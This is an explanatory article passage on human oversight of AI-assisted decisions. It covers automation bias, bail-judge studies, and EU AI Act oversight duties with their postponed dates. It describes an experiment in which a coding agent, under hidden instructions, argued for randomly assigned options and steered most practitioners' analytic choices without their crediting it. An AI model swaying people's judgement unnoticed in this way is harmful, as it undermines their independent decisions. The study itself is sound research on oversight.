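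A machine built to learn a user's values may still give different answers from the user. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes an attempt to build such agents with the people they would represent. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and they matched the people's answers best in scenarios where most people agreed. Part of the mismatch may come from the people, who had rarely thought about the scenarios before and might have answered differently on another day.

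### Choices with no single right answer

Professional work involves many smaller choices on which competent people differ. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from a machine, so it has no clear meaning for these choices. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) therefore tested whether people adopt a machine's preference when either option is defensible.

They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to separate causes from coincidences, to evaluate an advice programme for farms in a fictional cooperative. The participants worked with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and then recommended either extending the programme or ending it. On the way they had to make four choices, whose options Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

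| Choice | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Compare results, adjusting for other differences between farms | Compare how much results changed over time |
| Farms the estimate covers | All members of the cooperative | Only farms in the programme |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | In proportion to its production |

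A coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour for each of the four analytical choices and for the recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never distort the data, and change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. Across the four analytical choices, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

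Many participants probably had no view to give up. For 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that when participants had spoken first, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% if it agreed. There were 200 choices in all, so those two rates are based on at most about 46.

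The direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the opposite. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the difference was significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusts for participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). The earlier choices mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned by coin toss on those four choices were enough on their own to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

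Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

These last figures don't show that anyone surrendered their judgement. A good argument for measuring yield per hectare is just as good if a machine thought of it, and a person who asks "why did you choose this?" usually wants to hear the argument, not where it came from. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants had been persuaded or had gone along without being convinced. The trial also had no comparison group in which a human colleague argued for one side, so it can't show that a machine has more influence than a confident person would.

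The researchers had made the agent unusually one-sided, and participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of professional analysis. But an ordinary agent isn't neutral either. KIberblick reports that without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If hundreds of teams work with the same agent, they may all reach the same conclusion and mistake it for hundreds of independent confirmations.

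Removing the agent might lead to more serious methodological errors. Only three of the 50 participants who used it made such errors, compared with six of another 11 analysts who had chosen to work without one. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is weak evidence. A less drastic remedy is to have people write down which option they favour before they consult the agent, or to have the agent argue for both options.

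### Answering for the decision

When a qualified person signs a report, they normally confirm that they have judged the matter and will stand behind it. People who lose a loan, a job or their liberty have a strong claim to a decision made this way, since they need someone who can give reasons, listen to objections and take the blame for a mistake. A program can't be held to account by losing a professional licence or a judgeship.

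But a person who makes the final decision won't necessarily feel responsible for it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's prediction of risk stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, since a judge who releases someone on a program's advice can share the blame if it goes wrong.

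More accountability doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing contested elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. But misconduct before trial hardly changed.

The person may also be blamed for something they couldn't control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who has seconds to overrule a system they don't understand protects its maker and owner from blame, but does little for anyone the system harms.

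An organisation can provide much of what people want from accountability. A bank can explain its lending formula, correct an applicant's data, hear appeals and pay compensation without an employee approving every loan. People may even get better reasons from a short formula than from an official, because anyone can see which facts counted and by how much. This argument is weaker for a large neural network, because its own makers may be unable to state the reasons for its decisions, and for punishment, because many people think a human should have to face the person they condemn.

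Courts have begun to consider whether the person who formally makes a decision actually exercises judgement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws heavily on the score. This applies even if a loan officer merely passes on the result.

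### Noticing when the machine fails

The hotline screeners caught some of their program's mistakes, as did the radiologists in the German screening programme. This is the best evidence for keeping a person in the process as a safeguard. The experiments on automation bias and the risk of deskilling count against it.

A person who can spot a strange answer may still overlook a change in how the machine behaves. In June 2017, a risk-assessment tool for immigration detention in the United States stopped recommending release and began recommending detention far more often. Officers overrode it only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those who did, so human review did little to counteract the change. Officers and supervisors may have thought the change reflected new policy rather than a fault.

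Individual users would struggle to notice such a change, because each of them handles few cases. Suppose a machine's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A doctor who sees 20 of its answers and recognises every mistake would expect two errors instead of one, but would see two or more about a quarter of the time even at the old rate. An auditor who checks 400 answers would expect 40 errors instead of 20, and 40 would almost never occur by chance at the old rate.

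Regular testing is therefore the better way to detect a general decline, while people in the process are more useful for unusual cases that no test included. An auditor learns about a failure after it has affected someone, but a nurse who sees that the patient in the bed isn't the patient in the record can stop the mistake immediately.

### Laws that require a human overseer

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring, credit, education and the courts. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to:

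- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily, which the article calls "automation bias"
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system uses faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

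Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. An overseer trained only to beware of automation bias might reject more advice, both good and bad, as people did when cognitive forcing made them think first. In bail and hiring, where the evidence suggests people override advice too much, this could make decisions worse.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to start, and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) give the new dates:

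| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and justice | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also weakened the first of these. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now must take measures to support that knowledge. High-risk systems already on the market when the oversight duties begin will generally be exempt from them unless their makers significantly change the design, though a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues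 that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the delay has only postponed the problem.

Ben Green objects that such laws require too much of people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from around the world and compared what they require of overseers with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies require, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding it in the right cases. The policies may even do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the official who signs off on each decision, and let that official take the blame.

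Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate at all and to provide evidence that the oversight it proposes works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that the evidence is less bleak than Green suggests. The hotline screeners did what such policies ask of them, and so did one bail judge in ten. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that for oversight to work, the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and suitable intentions. A tired official with 200 files a day and no access to the records lacks the first two or three, but an agency can reduce the workload and grant access.

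Johann Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis but draws a different lesson. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he argues that lawmakers should assume that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or biased, as constitutions do with officials, and design safeguards against this. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and, where possible, decide in groups. Others would review their work.

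Both replies come close to Green's own proposal, because an agency has to test its overseers to know whether they meet such conditions. It could slip known errors and odd-looking correct answers into their ordinary caseload and count how many of each they override. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect problems and step in, but it sets no minimum score on such a test.
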